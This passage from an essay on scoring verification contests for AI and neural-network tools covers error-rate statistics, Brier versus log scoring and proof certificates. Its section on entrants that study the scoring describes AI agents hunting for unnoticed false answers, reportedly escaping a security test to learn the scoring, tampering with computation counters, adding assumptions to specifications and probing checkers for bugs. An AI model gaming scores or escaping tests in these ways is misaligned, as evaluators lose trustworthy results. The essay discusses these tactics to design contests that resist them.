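To show with 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below 0.1%, organisers need to check about 3,000 independent guarantees and find no errors. If they find one error, they need about 4,750 guarantees, and if they find two, about 6,300. Estimating an error rate near 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,000.

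SV-COMP has enough tasks to show that a tool's error rate is very low, but the neural network contests don't. Vibecheck reported 1,947 proofs in VNN-COMP's regular track in 2026 without a recorded error, which only shows that its error rate is below about one in 650. CROWN-Reach's 14 proofs in ARCH-COMP are compatible with an error rate of up to 19%, even if all 14 are right. Both figures assume that errors are independent and that the contest catches all of them.

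Missed errors also weaken the penalty. If organisers caught only one wrong answer in nineteen, as VNN-COMP did with SobolBox on safeNLP, the break-even error rate for a developer who cared only about points would rise from 0.1% to 1.9%.

A penalty this heavy would make the ranking depend on luck, and two equally reliable tools could easily end up at opposite ends of it. A tool with 2,000 guarantees gets 2,000 points if all are right, 999 if one is wrong and −2 if two are wrong. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the break-even rate, it has a 37% chance of making no errors, a 37% chance of making one and a 26% chance of making two or more.

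A claim such as "this model fails at most once in a million conversations" has to be scored differently, because a single failure does not refute it. Stanford AI Measurement Science's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which took entries from September to November 2026, comes close to what is needed. Entrants submit code that predicts whether an AI system answered a question correctly. The organisers score the predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 or 0), so an entrant's best strategy is to state the probability they believe.

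However, the Brier score barely penalizes forecasters for ignoring rare failures. If a system fails 0.1% of the time, a forecaster who predicts that it never fails scores only one millionth worse per question, on average, than one who correctly predicts 0.1%. A logarithmic score would correct this, because its penalty is unlimited when something happens that the forecaster called impossible. It would still take thousands of questions to tell the two forecasters apart reliably.

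Organisers could give credit only for guarantees with a certificate that a trusted program accepts, as the SAT competition does. They would then not have to infer a tool's reliability from its record. The remaining errors would come from the checker, the specification or the world model, and adding more tasks would do little to reveal them.

### Entrants that study the scoring

The error rates above apply to tools whose mistakes are accidental. A capable AI agent may look for tasks where a false answer would go unnoticed, or for weaknesses in the scoring. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had broken out of a security test, apparently above all to learn how the evaluators scored it.

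ARC's contest shows how organisers can prepare for such entrants. The organisers encourage the use of language models and acknowledge in their announcement that an entry could cheat the program that counts computation, for instance by changing the counts in memory. In the first phase, entries could compute outside the counter, but that time counted against them. The organisers banned this in the second phase, along with compiled code and background processes, and allowed only 0.4 seconds per network for uncounted bookkeeping. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* offered $500 to $5,000 for useful contributions, including reports of flaws, and promised to rescore all entries after any major change to the counter.

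An entrant can cheat on a test by stealing the answers or by writing a program that handles only the tested cases. A proof checker has no secret answers to steal. An agent may read its source code and try a million proofs, but if the checker is correct, any proof it accepts is valid for every case the statement covers. Dalrymple favors training AI on verified code partly because a trusted checker is much harder to exploit than a set of tests.

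The protection holds only if entrants can't change what they have to prove. With `magnitude` from the first section, an agent could add the assumption that `x` is never the lowest 32-bit number. Its proof would then be valid but useless to callers who pass that number. The organisers should keep their own copy of the statement, reject new assumptions, and run the checker on a machine that entrants cannot reach. An agent might also look for bugs in the checker, as researchers have done in SMT solvers using fuzzers. A formally verified checker has fewer of them. These measures don't help if the agent writes the specification, since it can choose one that is easy to satisfy, as language models often did on VerifyThis problems.

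### Credit and human judging

A guarantee depends on both the system and the verifier, so organisers would have to decide which to rank. In ARCH-COMP, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary navigation controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one that its developers had trained on whole sets of states. If entrants supplied both the system and the proof, they would have an incentive to build systems that are easy to verify, which would be welcome as long as the score also measured how well the system does its job. A contest for verifiers alone would have to give everyone the same systems.

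SMT-COMP's restrictions on derived tools would be hard to enforce when an agent can rewrite a published method in new code. The newer contests rely more on openness. In Stanford's contest, the top ten teams must publish their code under an open licence to appear in the final ranking. ARC has one kind of prize for the best score and another for its favourite algorithmic idea, which entrants describe in a report. Entrants can win the second kind for an explanation that others can reuse, even if a carefully tuned entry scores higher.

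A contest about AI guarantees would need people to judge specifications, as VerifyThis does. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that when an engineer approves a formal version of a requirement, the approval does not prove that the two match. Judges can make the approval more reliable by attacking the specification. The current call for proposals from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme funds teams that build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team then attacks each component. ARIA does not run this as a contest, but in a contest one team could publish a specification, and others could earn points for a system that meets it and still does something the written requirement forbids.

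This would work for a firewall, where everyone can agree on whether an attacker got in. With deception, the judges would first have to agree on whether a particular answer was deceptive, and they might disagree about the cases that matter most. They would also have far more to read if AI agents wrote the entries. AIcrowd handles large numbers of entries by checking every one automatically, passing suspicious ones to reviewers who work with AI agents, and leaving unresolved cases to a person. A flaw that the automatic checks miss may therefore never reach a human judge.
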